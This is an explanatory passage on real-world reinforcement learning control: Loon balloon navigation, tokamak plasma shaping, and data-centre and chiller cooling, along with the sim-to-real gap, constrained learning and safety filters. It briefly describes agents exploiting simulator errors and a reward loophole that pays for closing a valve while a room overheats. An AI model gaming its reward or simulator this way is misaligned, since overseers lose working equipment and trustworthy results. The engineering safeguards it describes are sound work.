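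The larger test lasted 39 days over the equatorial Pacific. A later version of the policy, called Perciatelli44, steered a group of balloons for nearly 3,000 flight hours in total. Candido reports that it kept balloons in range more often than StationSeeker and used less power, and *How to Drive a Balloon* puts the margins at 7 percent and 4 watts. The advantage looks smaller than in simulation, which may be partly because Loon had picked a location where StationSeeker was already known to perform very well, leaving less room for improvement.

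StationSeeker headed for the centre of the circle, often overshot and had to come back, whereas Perciatelli44 mostly stayed wherever it was inside the circle and saved its power for when it drifted out. This fits the reward, which was no higher at the centre than at the edge. *The Balloon Learning Environment* (Greaves and Castro, 2022) describes another learned behaviour, in which the agent sinks in the afternoon. Sinking takes more energy than rising, so a balloon that sinks while the sun powers the pump can still rise after dark using little power.

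Loon moved the learned controller into normal operations after the test. The network's weights didn't change during a flight, so the control system only had to run the latest observations through the network, which takes very little computation.

### Was reinforcement learning necessary?

The flights compared the learned policy with a hand-written controller, but not with a program that plans ahead using a model of the balloon. This was partly because engineers thought planning was impractical with so many possible action sequences and such uncertain winds. Pasetsky and colleagues tested that assumption five years later.

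Their planner calculates its actions instead of learning them by trial and error. Every 72 minutes it simulates the next 12 hours under several rough plans and picks the most promising one. It then calculates how a small change to each action would affect the balloon's later distance from the station, and adjusts the whole plan to reduce that distance. It never has to go through the $3^{960}$ alternatives one by one. The balloon carries out the first 72 minutes of the plan, then the planner starts again from the balloon's new position.

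Over 10,000 simulated two-day flights, the planner kept the balloon in range 39.4% of the time, compared with 31.8% for Perciatelli44. The planner also scored higher on Perciatelli44's own reward, 513 against 426, and broke the battery limits less often. It needed over a hundred times as much computation per decision, but each decision still took only about an eighth of a second.

Pasetsky and colleagues could not tell whether Perciatelli44's network was too limited for the task or had trained too little. The planner's advantage over Perciatelli44 shrank as they scaled up the noise in the winds, and disappeared at about three times the normal level. The planner treats its wind estimates as exact, while Perciatelli44 learned with unreliable forecasts. Perciatelli44's software also caps extreme wind speeds before they reach the network, which may help.

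The planner and Perciatelli44 were compared only in the public simulator, not in flight over the Pacific, and Perciatelli44 had trained in Loon's own simulator. Still, Loon's success is good evidence that a policy trained in a simulator can fly real balloons, though it is rather weak evidence that reinforcement learning was the best way to get one.

### Nineteen coils, ten thousand decisions a second

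A fusion plasma controller has a fraction of a millisecond to decide, whereas a balloon controller has minutes. Plasma is gas so hot that electrons have separated from their atoms. A tokamak uses magnetic fields to hold the plasma away from the walls of a doughnut-shaped vessel, because contact would cool the plasma and could damage the walls. Physicists want to try different plasma shapes because the shape affects how well the plasma keeps its heat and where its exhaust goes.

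*Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici and colleagues, 2022) describes a joint project of DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center on TCV, a research tokamak in Lausanne with a vessel 1.5 m high and about half a metre wide. Nineteen magnetic coils control the plasma. Engineers normally design separate controllers for the plasma's position, current and shape, and another program estimates the shape from magnetic measurements in real time. Each new shape requires a lot of new design work.

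The project replaced this arrangement with a single neural network. Ten thousand times a second, the network takes in about 90 magnetic and electrical measurements, along with the targets for that moment, and outputs a voltage for each of the 19 coils. Its inputs don't include the shape of the plasma, so it has to infer what it needs from the measurements.

The simulator calculates how the currents in the coils, the vessel and the plasma influence one another, and what shape the plasma takes when magnetic force and pressure balance. It uses a few adjustable numbers to represent the result of heat and current spreading within the plasma, rather than calculating the spread itself. This makes it fast enough for training, though still slow compared with a video game. The researchers ran 5,000 copies in parallel, and training usually took one to three days per task.

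Each objective, such as the right current or the right shape, received a score between 0 and 1. The reward combined these scores, giving extra weight to the worst one, so the agent could not do well by perfecting the current and neglecting the shape.

The learning algorithm trained two networks, a policy and a critic. The policy had to be small because it had only 50 microseconds to make each decision on the tokamak. The critic, which estimated the return, was needed only during training, so it could be much larger. It also had a memory, which helped it infer hidden features of the plasma from a series of measurements.

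### Keeping the policy where the simulator is right

A learning algorithm searches for whatever earns the most reward in the simulator, including states that the simulator models incorrectly. If the simulated plasma is unrealistically stable in some extreme condition, the agent may learn to steer the plasma into that condition, where the real plasma will behave differently.

Degrave and colleagues stopped the episode and gave the agent a large negative reward whenever the simulated plasma entered conditions in which they knew the simulator was unreliable. They called this "learned-region avoidance" and treated operating limits, such as the maximum current in a coil, the same way. The agent learned to stay in the part of the simulator that its designers trusted, but this method only works for faults that somebody has already found.

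In each experiment on TCV, a conventional controller created the plasma and handed it to the learned policy after just under a tenth of a second. The policy received no further tuning. In the basic test, it had to change the plasma's current and shape, move the plasma 10 cm and prepare it for a safe shutdown, all in about a second. The researchers considered errors of up to 2 cm in shape and 5 kiloamperes in current reasonable. The errors below are root-mean-square averages, which weight large deviations more heavily.

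| Plasma | Shape error | Current error |
|---|---|---|
| Basic test sequence | 0.75 cm | 0.62 kA |
| Stretched to 1.9 times as tall as wide | 1.6 cm | 1.2 kA |
| Shape proposed for the ITER reactor, with extra heating | 1.4 cm | 2.6 kA |
| Backward D ("negative triangularity") | 1.3 cm | 3.5 kA |
| "Snowflake", which spreads the exhaust over several places | 0.65 cm | 0.50 kA |

The stretched plasma is harder to hold because a small vertical drift grows quickly. The controller can make only about seven decisions in the time such a drift takes to nearly triple.

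In the most unusual result, the policy kept two separate plasmas, called droplets, steady in the vessel at once for the full 200 milliseconds of the test. Degrave and colleagues think conventional methods could probably have done this too, but only after a great deal of engineering. With reinforcement learning, they mainly had to change the starting state in the simulator and write a new reward. That saving in design work is probably the strongest argument for the method, since the experiments measured accuracy against targets and did not compare the policy with conventional controllers.

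### Fusion control since 2022

Researchers have since extended the same approach from shaping the plasma to preventing its collapse. In a tearing instability, magnetic field lines inside the plasma break and reconnect, which can lead to a disruption, the sudden loss of the whole plasma. In *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning* (2024), Jaemin Seo and colleagues trained a controller for DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego. Seo had earlier used reinforcement learning to plan plasma heating at KSTAR in South Korea.

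The DIII-D team had no fast equations that predicted tearing well, so they trained a neural network on past experiments to estimate how likely a tearing instability was in the near future. The policy practiced in a simulator built from this network. While the predicted risk stayed below a threshold, the reward rose with the plasma's pressure, which a reactor needs to be high. Above the threshold, the policy received a penalty. On the real machine, the policy adjusted the heating beams and the plasma's shape, and kept the estimated risk below the threshold while the pressure stayed high.

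A simulator learned from experimental records can include effects that nobody knows how to calculate quickly. But it is reliable only under conditions close to those in earlier experiments, which is also the weakness of offline learning. Degrave and colleagues considered using TCV's archive of experiments but doubted that it was varied enough, especially for plasma shapes that no one had yet produced.

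Physics simulators have also improved. Google DeepMind's *Accelerating fusion science through learned plasma control* (2022) now includes a note about TORAX, a plasma simulator whose code the company released in May 2024. TORAX models how heat, particles and current move through the plasma, which the simulator used for the TCV experiments left out.

### The simulation-to-reality gap

The difference between a policy's performance in the simulator and in the real environment has a simple definition. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, write it as the value of some measure of performance in simulation minus its value in reality. With expected return as the measure, the gap for a policy π is

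$$G(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{sim}}\left[\sum_{k} \gamma^k R_{k+1}\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\left[\sum_{k} \gamma^k R_{k+1}\right]$$

where both sums come from the same policy. A small gap does not mean a good policy, because a policy that fails in both places has no gap at all. The gap can even be negative, for instance if a balloon flies somewhere with easier winds than the simulated average.

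Liu and colleagues divide the causes into four groups, one for each part of the decision process. The balloons and the tokamak supply examples of all four.

The agent's observations in deployment differ from those in training. TCV's real sensors are noisy and slightly late, so the researchers measured the noise and delay and added them to the simulator. Language-model agents have the same problem. Liu and colleagues cite tests in which users made requests in different languages but the software tools expected English values. One model, Qwen3-Next-80B, made errors in 5.5% of its tool calls for English requests and 46.5% for Chinese ones. It often understood the request and chose the right tool, but filled in a value in Chinese.

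The agent's command can have a different effect on the real machine than in the simulator. When the current in one of the TCV tokamak's coils changes direction and the requested voltage is too low, the power supply can get stuck and deliver nothing for a while. Degrave and colleagues added a penalty for currents near zero, and the policy learned to raise the voltage as the current crossed zero.

Transitions, the ways the environment responds to actions, differ from those in the simulator. A real balloon may drift east where it was forecast to drift west. In the tokamak, heating changes the inside of the plasma in ways the simulator did not calculate.

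In the simulator, Loon's policy earned reward for keeping a balloon near a station. Alexander and colleagues report that time in the service region turned out to be useful only if the balloon could also connect to the network, directly or through another balloon. A balloon could therefore have matched its simulated score exactly and still have provided no service. Loon changed its measure of successful navigation to account for this.

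The observation and action gaps alone can be very large. In *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Zhou, Tavallaie and colleagues (2026) had an agent trained on a simulated Atari game play on a separate computer, watching through a camera and sending key presses through a hardware-emulated keyboard. The task was still a video game, but the agent's performance fell by 1,160% of the human level. An owner could not have foreseen this drop from the simulated score alone.

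### Randomised simulation

Designers can reduce the gap between the simulator and reality by making the simulator more accurate, but they will never get every detail right. Randomised simulation, also called domain randomisation, addresses the remaining errors by changing the simulator from one episode to the next. The agent has to find a policy that works across many slightly different simulated worlds, and the designers hope that the real world resembles some of them.

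Let ξ stand for the uncertain properties of the environment, such as the plasma's electrical resistance, and $p(\xi)$ for the distribution from which the designers draw them. Training then looks for

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p(\xi)} \left[ \mathbb{E}_{\pi,\xi} \left[ \sum_{k} \gamma^k R_{k+1} \right] \right]$$

The inner average is the expected return in one version of the simulator, and the outer one runs over all versions.

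Suppose the resistance could be low, medium or high. A finely tuned policy scores 20, 100 and 20 in the three cases, and a more cautious one scores 80, 85 and 80. An agent that trains only on medium resistance will learn the finely tuned policy. If all three values are equally likely in training, the policies average about 47 and 82, so the agent will learn the cautious one. That policy scores 15 points lower at medium resistance but 60 points higher at low or high resistance.

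For most of the TCV experiments, the researchers varied the plasma's resistance, pressure and current distribution, drawing new values for each episode and keeping them fixed until it ended. They hid these values from the agent because no sensor on the real machine measures them directly. The same policy later worked with extra heating, which changes the plasma considerably. The noise in Loon's winds served a similar purpose, but it also varied from place to place within a flight.

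The range is hard to choose because one that is too narrow may exclude real conditions, while one that is too wide makes the agent spend its training on conditions that never occur and may make it too cautious in those that do. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues had found that wider variation slowed learning in their simulated walkers. Degrave and colleagues therefore took their ranges from measurements of earlier TCV experiments, so even a policy trained entirely in simulation depended on years of work with the real machine.

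Randomisation can't help with something the designers forgot to include. Training with it also optimises average performance, so a rare but disastrous condition may have little influence on the result. Designers who care most about such conditions can train for the worst case within a range, though this usually makes ordinary performance somewhat worse.

### What freezing the policy buys

Freezing a policy lets engineers test exactly what they will use. During learning, the TCV policy chose each voltage partly at random so that it could explore. For the real machine, the researchers removed the randomness, so the same measurements and targets always produced the same voltages. They turned this version into a fast program and checked that it always finished within its 50 microseconds. If the policy had kept learning, each update would have produced a different program from the one they had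 checked.

Freezing the policy also avoids the risks of exploring on real equipment, where an experimental voltage could end a plasma and an experimental descent could leave a balloon without power before dawn.

Owners can still replace a frozen policy with a better one. Loon flew at least two versions, and its navigation ran in data centres, where Loon could change software at any time. It was more careful with software on the balloons. A new release for the communications equipment usually ran on one balloon for about a day before going to others, but Loon still lost the use of two communications units out of hundreds. The balloons remained under control and landed normally. Loon never updated the onboard flight software after launch.

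### What freezing gives up

A policy with learning switched off cannot adapt, so if a pump wears out or a coil is replaced, it keeps applying what it learned about the old one. In a minor example, TCV's controllers had a steady error in some quantities, including how far the plasma was stretched. Continued learning might have removed the error, which a frozen policy would repeat in every experiment.

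Switching learning off is less limiting than it sounds, because a policy with fixed weights still reacts to what it observes. If the plasma drifts upward, the next measurements show it and the voltages change within a ten-thousandth of a second. On the balloons, the policy stayed the same, but its wind estimate improved during the flight as new measurements arrived. Keeping the policy fixed while updating its information seems sensible when the uncertain part of the environment can be measured, like the wind.

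A policy with a memory could adapt further by using recent events to identify the kind of plasma it was controlling. Degrave and colleagues suggest this as a way to remove the steady errors, but warn that such a policy might fit the simulator too closely and do worse on the real machine.

Learning on the real equipment is worth considering when errors do little harm. Zhou and colleagues also trained an agent directly on their camera-and-keyboard Atari system, and it reached about 49% of the human level after 10 million steps. Some robots keep learning on hardware for the same reason. A tokamak offers far fewer opportunities to learn this way because each experiment is short and expensive.

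This approach depends on an accurate simulator for both training and testing. If the simulator is wrong about a coil, the agent learns the wrong response and will still pass a test in the same simulator. Only a trial on the real equipment can reveal the mistake. The TCV simulator could draw on good equations for the shape of a plasma, and the Loon simulator on decades of wind records. Nothing comparable exists for human users, whose reactions are much harder to simulate.

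Both systems also had protection that did not depend on the policy. Loon had its safety layer, and flight engineers supervised the fleet around the clock. Degrave and colleagues state that their controllers are not guaranteed to avoid disruptions, even though training penalised the conditions that lead to them. For a tokamak that can't tolerate certain disruptions, they recommend a separate protection system, such as a simpler controller that can take over.

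## Cooling plants: learning on running equipment under hard limits

Cooling plants change more slowly than fusion plasmas, but they are hard to simulate because every building has its own combination of pumps, chillers and pipes, and the equipment wears. A detailed physical model takes a lot of work, which owners of older buildings can rarely justify. Some engineers have therefore let a controller learn on the running plant, where its errors can cause hot rooms, overheated servers or a higher electricity bill. The controller has to save energy and keep temperatures, pressures and flows within limits, even while it is still learning.

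### From advice to direct control at Google

Servers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and removing that heat takes more electricity. In 2016 Google and DeepMind used records from thousands of sensors to train neural networks that predicted a data centre's power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of the building's total energy use to the energy its computers use. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, so the system could rule out settings that would break operating limits. It recommended the remaining settings to the data centre's operators, who checked and applied them.

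*DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) reports that DeepMind's recommendations cut cooling energy by 40% and the PUE overhead, the part of the ratio above 1, by 15%. In a data centre with a PUE of 1.12, for example, a 15% cut in overhead would lower the ratio to about 1.10 and save less than 2% of the building's total energy. The published evidence is a graph of one typical test day, on which PUE dropped when the recommendations were switched on and rose when they were switched off.

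The operators found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort, so Google let the system act by itself. Gasparik, Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control*, describe a program that reads the sensors every five minutes, predicts the energy use of many combinations of actions and sends the best permitted one to the plant. Google built in eight safety mechanisms. The program discards low-confidence actions and checks the rest against the operators' list of limits. The local control system then checks the command against its own limits. Operators can leave AI control at any time, which returns the plant to its ordinary rules. Google also kept the system within a narrower range than the equipment allowed, giving up some savings.

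Over nine months, the improvement in energy used per unit of cooling, compared with the plant's earlier performance, grew from 12% to about 30%. Learning may not explain all of this growth, because the weather also changed during that time. One operator praised how the system used winter conditions to produce colder water.

Neither announcement uses the term reinforcement learning. In 2016 the learned part was prediction from past records, which is supervised learning, and people carried out the actions. The 2018 system comes closer because its own actions produced data that it could later learn from. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes its core algorithm as similar to Google's. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts the 2022 work as reinforcement learning, but leaves out Google's data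 centres until a public primary source shows that the controller did more than predict. Google's 30% is therefore rather weak evidence for trial and error on a live plant. The 2022 paper provides better evidence and much more detail.

### Twelve settings every five minutes

Luo and colleagues from DeepMind, Google and the building-controls company Trane ran their system at two sites. One was a university plant that cooled several buildings, and the other served a complex with a shopping centre, restaurants, flats and a clinic. A chiller plant makes cold water and pumps it around the buildings. Its chillers, which work like very large refrigerators, move heat into a second loop of water, and cooling towers release that heat outdoors.

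A rule-based program called the Sequence of Operations normally decides which machines run and gives each one a target, or setpoint, such as a water temperature. The learned controller took over these decisions, while the existing control loops still adjusted the equipment to reach each setpoint. Its state was 50 sensor readings, and its action was 12 values, such as the water temperature of each chiller and the number of pumps to run. The reward was the negative of the plant's energy use over five minutes. The task had no episodes because operators cannot reset a plant while it is cooling a clinic.

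The controller had to respect 59 limits on its actions and 24 limits on what the sensors would read afterwards. Every five minutes it went through these steps:

1. It generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings that respected all the action limits.
2. Ten neural networks predicted the energy use of each combination over the next 15 minutes, and the highest or lowest value that each limited sensor reading would reach. The networks had the same design but different random starting weights.
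3. The controller removed any combination that seemed likely to break a limit. For a reading with upper limit $u$, a combination stayed only if $\mu_c + \alpha\sigma_c \le u$, where $\mu_c$ is the average of the ten predictions, $\sigma_c$ is their spread and α was set to 1.
4. It usually chose the combination with the lowest $\mu_E + \alpha\sigma_E$, the same sum calculated for energy. In 5% of cases it explored by picking at random from the remaining combinations, with a preference for low values of $\mu_E - \alpha\sigma_E$.
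5. The building's own control system checked the command and could change it before passing it to the equipment.

Suppose the water must stay at or below 45 °F. A combination with a prediction of 44.5 °F and a spread of 0.2 passes, but one with a prediction of 44.2 °F and a spread of 1.0 fails, even though its expected temperature is lower. When the controller explores, it favours combinations on which the networks disagree, because the networks will learn more from trying them. It explores only among combinations that have passed the filter, whereas the random moves of epsilon-greedy exploration can lead over the cliff.

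### Why the old records were not enough

The project had less than a year of records from the Sequence of Operations, which follows fixed rules and leaves many settings unchanged for long periods. Networks trained on these records predicted energy use well, but their predictions barely changed when the proposed action changed. The networks could predict accurately from the weather and the building's demand alone, so the usual measure of prediction error didn't reveal the problem. A controller can't use such predictions to choose between running one chiller and running two.

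The researchers therefore worked with cooling engineers to write a few dozen tests of cause and effect. For example, switching from two chillers to one at low demand should lower the predicted energy use. They also chose the inputs for each prediction separately, so that the networks had to use the actions. Some relationships were still missing, including the effect of running more condenser water pumps, which use a lot of power. In the end they trained only on data from the learned controller, although the old records were about ten times as large, and this choice is a good argument for exploring on a live plant.

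*From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a different problem with logs, in a hotel project. The team first built a simulator that looked up similar moments in the building's records. The old controller had opened the cooling valves when rooms got hot, so open valves coincided with hot rooms in the records. For some units, the simulator reproduced this correlation instead of the cooling effect of opening a valve. The team dropped the simulator, and the second version of the controller learns directly from recorded sequences of action and response.

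At the two Trane sites, the researchers could not test new versions in a simulator either, and they found it hard to judge a new policy from old data (off-policy evaluation), so human control was important. The Sequence of Operations ran the plant by default until an operator switched on the learned controller. It took over again automatically if the learned controller broke a limit by more than a tolerated amount or found no permitted action. The researchers or Trane could also switch the learned controller off. An operator then had to switch the learned controller back on by hand.

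Sometimes no action passed the filter because the limits contradicted one another. The managers could recognise a bad situation, but they had never had to write down every limit precisely. In other cases, the researchers noticed that the new limits prohibited sensible actions that had been taken under the old rules. They worked with Trane to loosen those limits, so the safety rules also went through trial and error on the live plant.

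### The live comparison

The two controllers ran the plant on alternate days for three months, so that both faced similar weather and demand. The researchers discarded data from the first two hours after each switch. They compared only hours with similar outdoor temperature and demand, and averaged the differences.

The learned controller used about 9% less energy at the university and 13% less at the commercial complex. It stayed within the sensor limits about as often as the Sequence of Operations, which also broke some of them at times. Trane's rules were a fairly strong baseline, since engineers had tuned them while preparing the sites. One source of savings was colder water from the cooling towers, which increased the towers' energy use but reduced the chillers' by more.

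This is much better evidence than a comparison with last year's energy bill, but it has limits. Each trial lasted one season. Savings at one site grew during the trial, which could be due to learning, software fixes or weather that made saving energy easier. There was no time to test which parts of the system mattered, so the result supports the system as a whole, including the engineers' rules for how many chillers to run. The reward counted only the plant's energy use, so it would not have included any extra work by fans inside the buildings.

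### Trials reported in 2025 and 2026

Such trials are still unusual. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) cites an earlier review by Wang and Hong, which found that only 11% of studies of reinforcement learning for buildings had tested it in a real building. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) concludes that the algorithms have advanced faster than the evidence from deployment. Large companies do use the method, though. Meta's *Simulator based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) reports that a controller trained in a simulator lowered energy and water use in its data centres.

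The largest recent trial with detailed results took place in a commercial data centre in China during 2024. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy entirely on recorded data to set the fan speeds and water valves of the units that blow cold air into two server rooms. The operator first let the policy control 4 of the 10 or 11 units in a room, then 6, then all of them. Over more than 2,000 hours, the policy used 14 to 21% less energy than the standard controllers and broke no safety limit.

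The energy measure covered only the air-cooling units. The policy slowed their fans, whose power use rises with the cube of their speed, and opened the water valves slightly more, which can shift some of the work to chillers elsewhere in the building. The highest savings come from comparing the policy's performance in autumn with the old controller's in May. Two 14-day tests in June and July are more convincing because the seasons match. In those tests, the policy was more efficient at every level of server demand, but it controlled only four units.

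Measuring only part of a building can badly distort the result. Khabbazi and Kircher (2026), in *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings*, simulated a house in which a better controller heats one quarter of the floor area. Over five cold days it saves $1.83 there, but heat flows in from the warmer rooms next door, whose heating costs rise by $1.21. The true saving is $0.62, about a third of the apparent one. In their simplest case, the overestimate relative to the true saving is

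$$e = \frac{\alpha_{12}}{\alpha_{10}}$$

where $\alpha_{12}$ is how easily heat passes between the controlled room and its neighbours, and $\alpha_{10}$ is how easily it passes between that room and the outdoors. If the controlled room has no outside wall, the true saving is zero. Of 80 field studies in commercial buildings, only 34 controlled a whole building, and none of the others explicitly corrected for this effect.

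Other recent projects are further from showing savings on a running plant:

- Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse*, report a saving of 4.09% from a learned policy, but they measured it in a detailed simulation of a data centre. The simulation's prediction of total cooling power was off by 1.86% on average, which is nearly half the size of the saving. Some of that error would cancel out, since both controllers ran in the same simulation.
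- Ali and colleagues' hotel controller learns from new records every night, but so far it has only run in "shadow" mode on 104 units. It suggests valve positions that nobody carries out, so its effect on comfort and energy is still unknown.

Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that the double-digit savings in such reports are not always comparable and may give operators little information about their own buildings. This seems right, since the percentages above refer to a whole chiller plant, a group of fans and a simulation.

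### When last month's experience is wrong

Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, name scarce experience and a changing environment as the two main obstacles outside games and simulators. A cooling plant presents both obstacles. Luo and colleagues collected about 300 data points a day from a plant that kept changing.

Minerals, dirt and bacterial films build up on a chiller's heat exchangers over months or years and make it less efficient. Cleaning them abruptly raises efficiency again, so the data recorded before the cleaning understate how well the chiller now runs. Suppose a dirty chiller uses 120 kW for 60 days, then 100 kW after a technician cleans it. Five days after the cleaning, its average over all the records is still about 118 kW. A controller that relies on this average will prefer another chiller that uses 110 kW, and will then collect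 hardly any new data on the clean one. It could discover the improvement if it explored by occasionally running the clean chiller anyway.

Sensors drift too. At one site, a chiller's own thermometer read 2 °F higher than the one in the shared supply pipe, where the limit was 45 °F. The controller learned to set the chiller to 47 °F, which saved energy and still gave 45 °F water in the pipe. But if a technician corrected the chiller's thermometer, the same setting would produce water 2 °F over the limit until the controller adapted. The software that turned the controller's commands into machine settings also changed several times during the trial.

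The control problem also changes with the seasons. In cold weather, some plants can cool water without running the chillers' compressors, so the available actions and limits are different. The controller saved more when the weather was cool and demand was low, probably because equipment running near full capacity leaves fewer choices. Data from summer and autumn are therefore a poor guide to January, even if the plant itself has not changed.

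Retraining every day helps, but designers must still decide how much old data to keep. Discarding last winter's records would remove outdated information about a chiller, but might also remove the only information about cold weather. Ali and colleagues train their hotel controller each night on a mix of that day's records and older ones, keeping the new policy close to the one in use. Nightly training is slower than updating after every observation, but it lets them test each new policy on days left out of training before it replaces the old one.

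### A price on violations

An engineer can discourage violations by subtracting a penalty from the reward. Zhan and colleagues do this for warm air in the server room. Leaving out the terms for the valves and for the air leaving the units, their reward is

$$r = r_0 - \beta_1 \sum_m f_m^3 - \beta_2 \sum_n \ln\left(1 + e^{T_n - \rho}\right)$$

where $r_0$ is a constant, $f_m$ is the speed of fan $m$, $T_n$ is the temperature at sensor $n$ and ρ is the temperature limit. The last term is close to zero well below the limit and grows steadily above it. The engineers have to choose the weights $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ beforehand. If $\beta_2$ is too low, the policy will save energy by letting the room overheat. If it is too high, the policy will cool the room far more than necessary.

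Even a small mistake in the reward can matter. Ali and colleagues decided not to reward energy use below a target, because the agent could then earn reward by closing a valve while the room got hotter. Luo and colleagues found it very hard to get penalty values from building managers. A manager may know that the water should stay below 45 °F but not how many kilowatt-hours of savings would justify exceeding that by one degree.

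A constrained Markov decision process avoids asking for this exchange rate. It adds a cost $c(s,a)$ and a limit $d$ to the ordinary decision process. The cost could be 1 for every five minutes in which the water is too warm and 0 otherwise. The agent then has to solve

$$\max_\pi \; J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

where $J_R$ is the expected return and $J_C$ is the expected total cost. Engineers can add further costs, each with its own limit.

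Lagrangian methods turn the limit into a price that adjusts itself. The price, called a Lagrange multiplier and written λ, starts at some value, often zero, and the agent maximises

$$J_R(\pi) - \lambda\left(J_C(\pi) - d\right)$$

After each round of learning, the algorithm changes the price:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_C(\pi) - d)\right)$$

The penalty weight rises when violations exceed the limit and falls when they are below it, but it never drops below zero. The step size η sets how quickly the weight changes.

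Suppose the limit is 2 violations a day and a controller can choose from three policies. The last three columns show the total, in kilowatt-hours, of energy use plus λ for each violation. The lowest total is best.

| Policy | Energy per day | Violations per day | Total at λ = 0 | Total at λ = 3 | Total at λ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 930 | 8 | 930 | 954 | 978 |
| Balanced | 950 | 2 | 950 | 956 | 962 |
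| Cautious | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The controller starts with λ = 0 and chooses the bold policy. With η = 0.5 and one update a day, λ rises to 3 after the first day, which is still too low to change the choice. After the second day, λ reaches 6 and the controller switches to the balanced policy. That policy has exactly 2 violations a day, so λ stops changing.

The method found a suitable penalty for violations without the manager having to set one, but it took 16 violations in two days to do so, when the limit allowed 4. Real algorithms usually need far more than two updates, and the penalty can swing up and down because the policy takes time to react to it. On a running plant, these violations would affect a real building, so a Lagrangian method is better suited to training in a simulator or on recorded data than to learning from scratch on the plant.

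### Why an average is a weak limit

The standard constraint applies to expected cost, and very different policies can have the same expected cost. One policy causes a loss of 1 every day. Another has a 99% chance of no loss and a 1% chance of a loss of 100. Their averages are

$$1 \times 1 = 1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.99 \times 0 + 0.01 \times 100 = 1$$

A limit of $d = 1$ allows both policies. If a loss of 1 means a slightly warm office and a loss of 100 means a server room shuts down, no sensible operator would treat them as equal.

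Designers can set a limit on the tail of the distribution instead. One option is to limit the probability of a large loss, for example by allowing at most a 0.1% chance of a loss above 10. This rules out the second policy. Another is to limit the average loss over the worst 1% of days, which is 1 for the first policy and 100 for the second. (Statisticians call this measure conditional value at risk.)

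Tail limits are hard to check because the data contain few rare events. Zhan and colleagues reported 2,000 hours without a violation, or about 83 days. If a serious failure had a 1% chance each day, independently of other days, the chance of seeing none in that time would be $0.99^{83}$, or about 43%. Their result is good evidence that the policy doesn't break limits regularly, but it can't rule out rare, serious failures.

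### Safety Gym and later tests

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, OpenAI, 2019) introduced Safety Gym, the best-known early test of constrained learning. In its simulated tasks, a robot has to reach a goal, press a button or push a box without entering hazardous areas or hitting fragile objects. The layout changes every episode. The simulator reports safety violations as a cost, separate from the reward, and the main experiments allowed an average cost of 25 per episode of 1,000 steps.

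Ordinary algorithms collected a lot of reward but exceeded the limit by a wide margin. Versions with a Lagrange multiplier, which acts as an adjustable penalty, mostly ended up close to the limit, with less reward. Constrained policy optimisation is more complicated and has stronger theory behind it. It tries to keep every update within the limit, but errors in its approximations led it to exceed the limit on most tasks, so the simpler penalty worked better at the time.

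Safety Gym recorded safety violations as a cost, and measured that cost separately for the policy at the end of training and as an average over all training steps. An agent can break thousands of vases before it becomes very safe, and a low final cost would not show this. The final cost matters most for a frozen policy, but when a policy learns on the plant, every violation during training happens on real equipment.

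Safety-Gymnasium, which Ji, Zhang and colleagues released in 2023, replaced the ageing original and added tasks with camera images and several agents. On this benchmark, SafeDreamer, a 2023 system that combines a Lagrange multiplier with practice inside a learned world model, brought safety violations close to zero on a range of tasks. This is a large improvement on the 2019 results, but it applies to agents that have finished training. During training, they still had to learn by trial and error which actions were unsafe.

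Newer tests on cooling systems also mostly measure finished policies. *LC-Opt* (2025) simulates liquid cooling in a data centre, with learned controllers for the cooling towers and the groups of servers. Standard industry rules kept temperatures in the ideal range 76.9% of the time. Learned control of the towers raised this to 79.2%, but the towers used about 4% more power. Learned control of the server groups, including their valves, left it almost unchanged at 77.1%, but the towers used about 8% less power. With either controller, temperatures were still outside the ideal range more than a fifth of the time, though this is not necessarily dangerous.

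Zhan and colleagues ran a stricter test on real equipment, a small room with 22 servers and one cooling unit. They lowered the temperature limit to 22 °C and ran each method for six hours at three levels of demand. Two earlier learning methods, CCA and CQL, used little energy but let the air get too warm. Their own method had no violations. The policies had learned from recorded data, so this test counted only violations after training. At the two Trane sites, the controller learned while it was cooling the buildings, so training and use were not separate.

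### Blocking an action before it is taken

A filter works differently from a penalty. It stands between the policy and the equipment, and blocks or changes unsafe actions before they take effect. Luo and colleagues removed unsafe combinations from a list. Where the policy proposes a single action $a$, the filter can instead replace it with the nearest safe one:

$$a_{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_{a' \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}} \lVert a' - a \rVert$$

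Here $\mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}$ is the set of safe actions in the current state. In the hotel project, for example, a valve may move by at most 10 percentage points in one step. If the valve is at 40% and the policy outputs 75%, the filter sends 50%. The controller records the position sent to the valve, because otherwise it would learn from an action that was never taken.

Zhang and colleagues point out that a policy corrected by a filter may perform worse than the original, so they also recommend testing corrected policies in a simulation of the plant before using them. A filter can interfere with training too. Ali and colleagues originally had an algorithm adjust how much the policy explored, but its target level of randomness was impossible under the 10-point rule, so they replaced it with a fixed schedule.

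A filter can guarantee a limit on an action without any information about the building. The hotel's valves will never move by more than 10 points in a step, whatever the neural network outputs. But this does not guarantee that room temperature stays within limits, because a valve that moves slowly can still end up fully closed on a hot day. To guarantee that, a filter needs a way to predict how the plant will respond.

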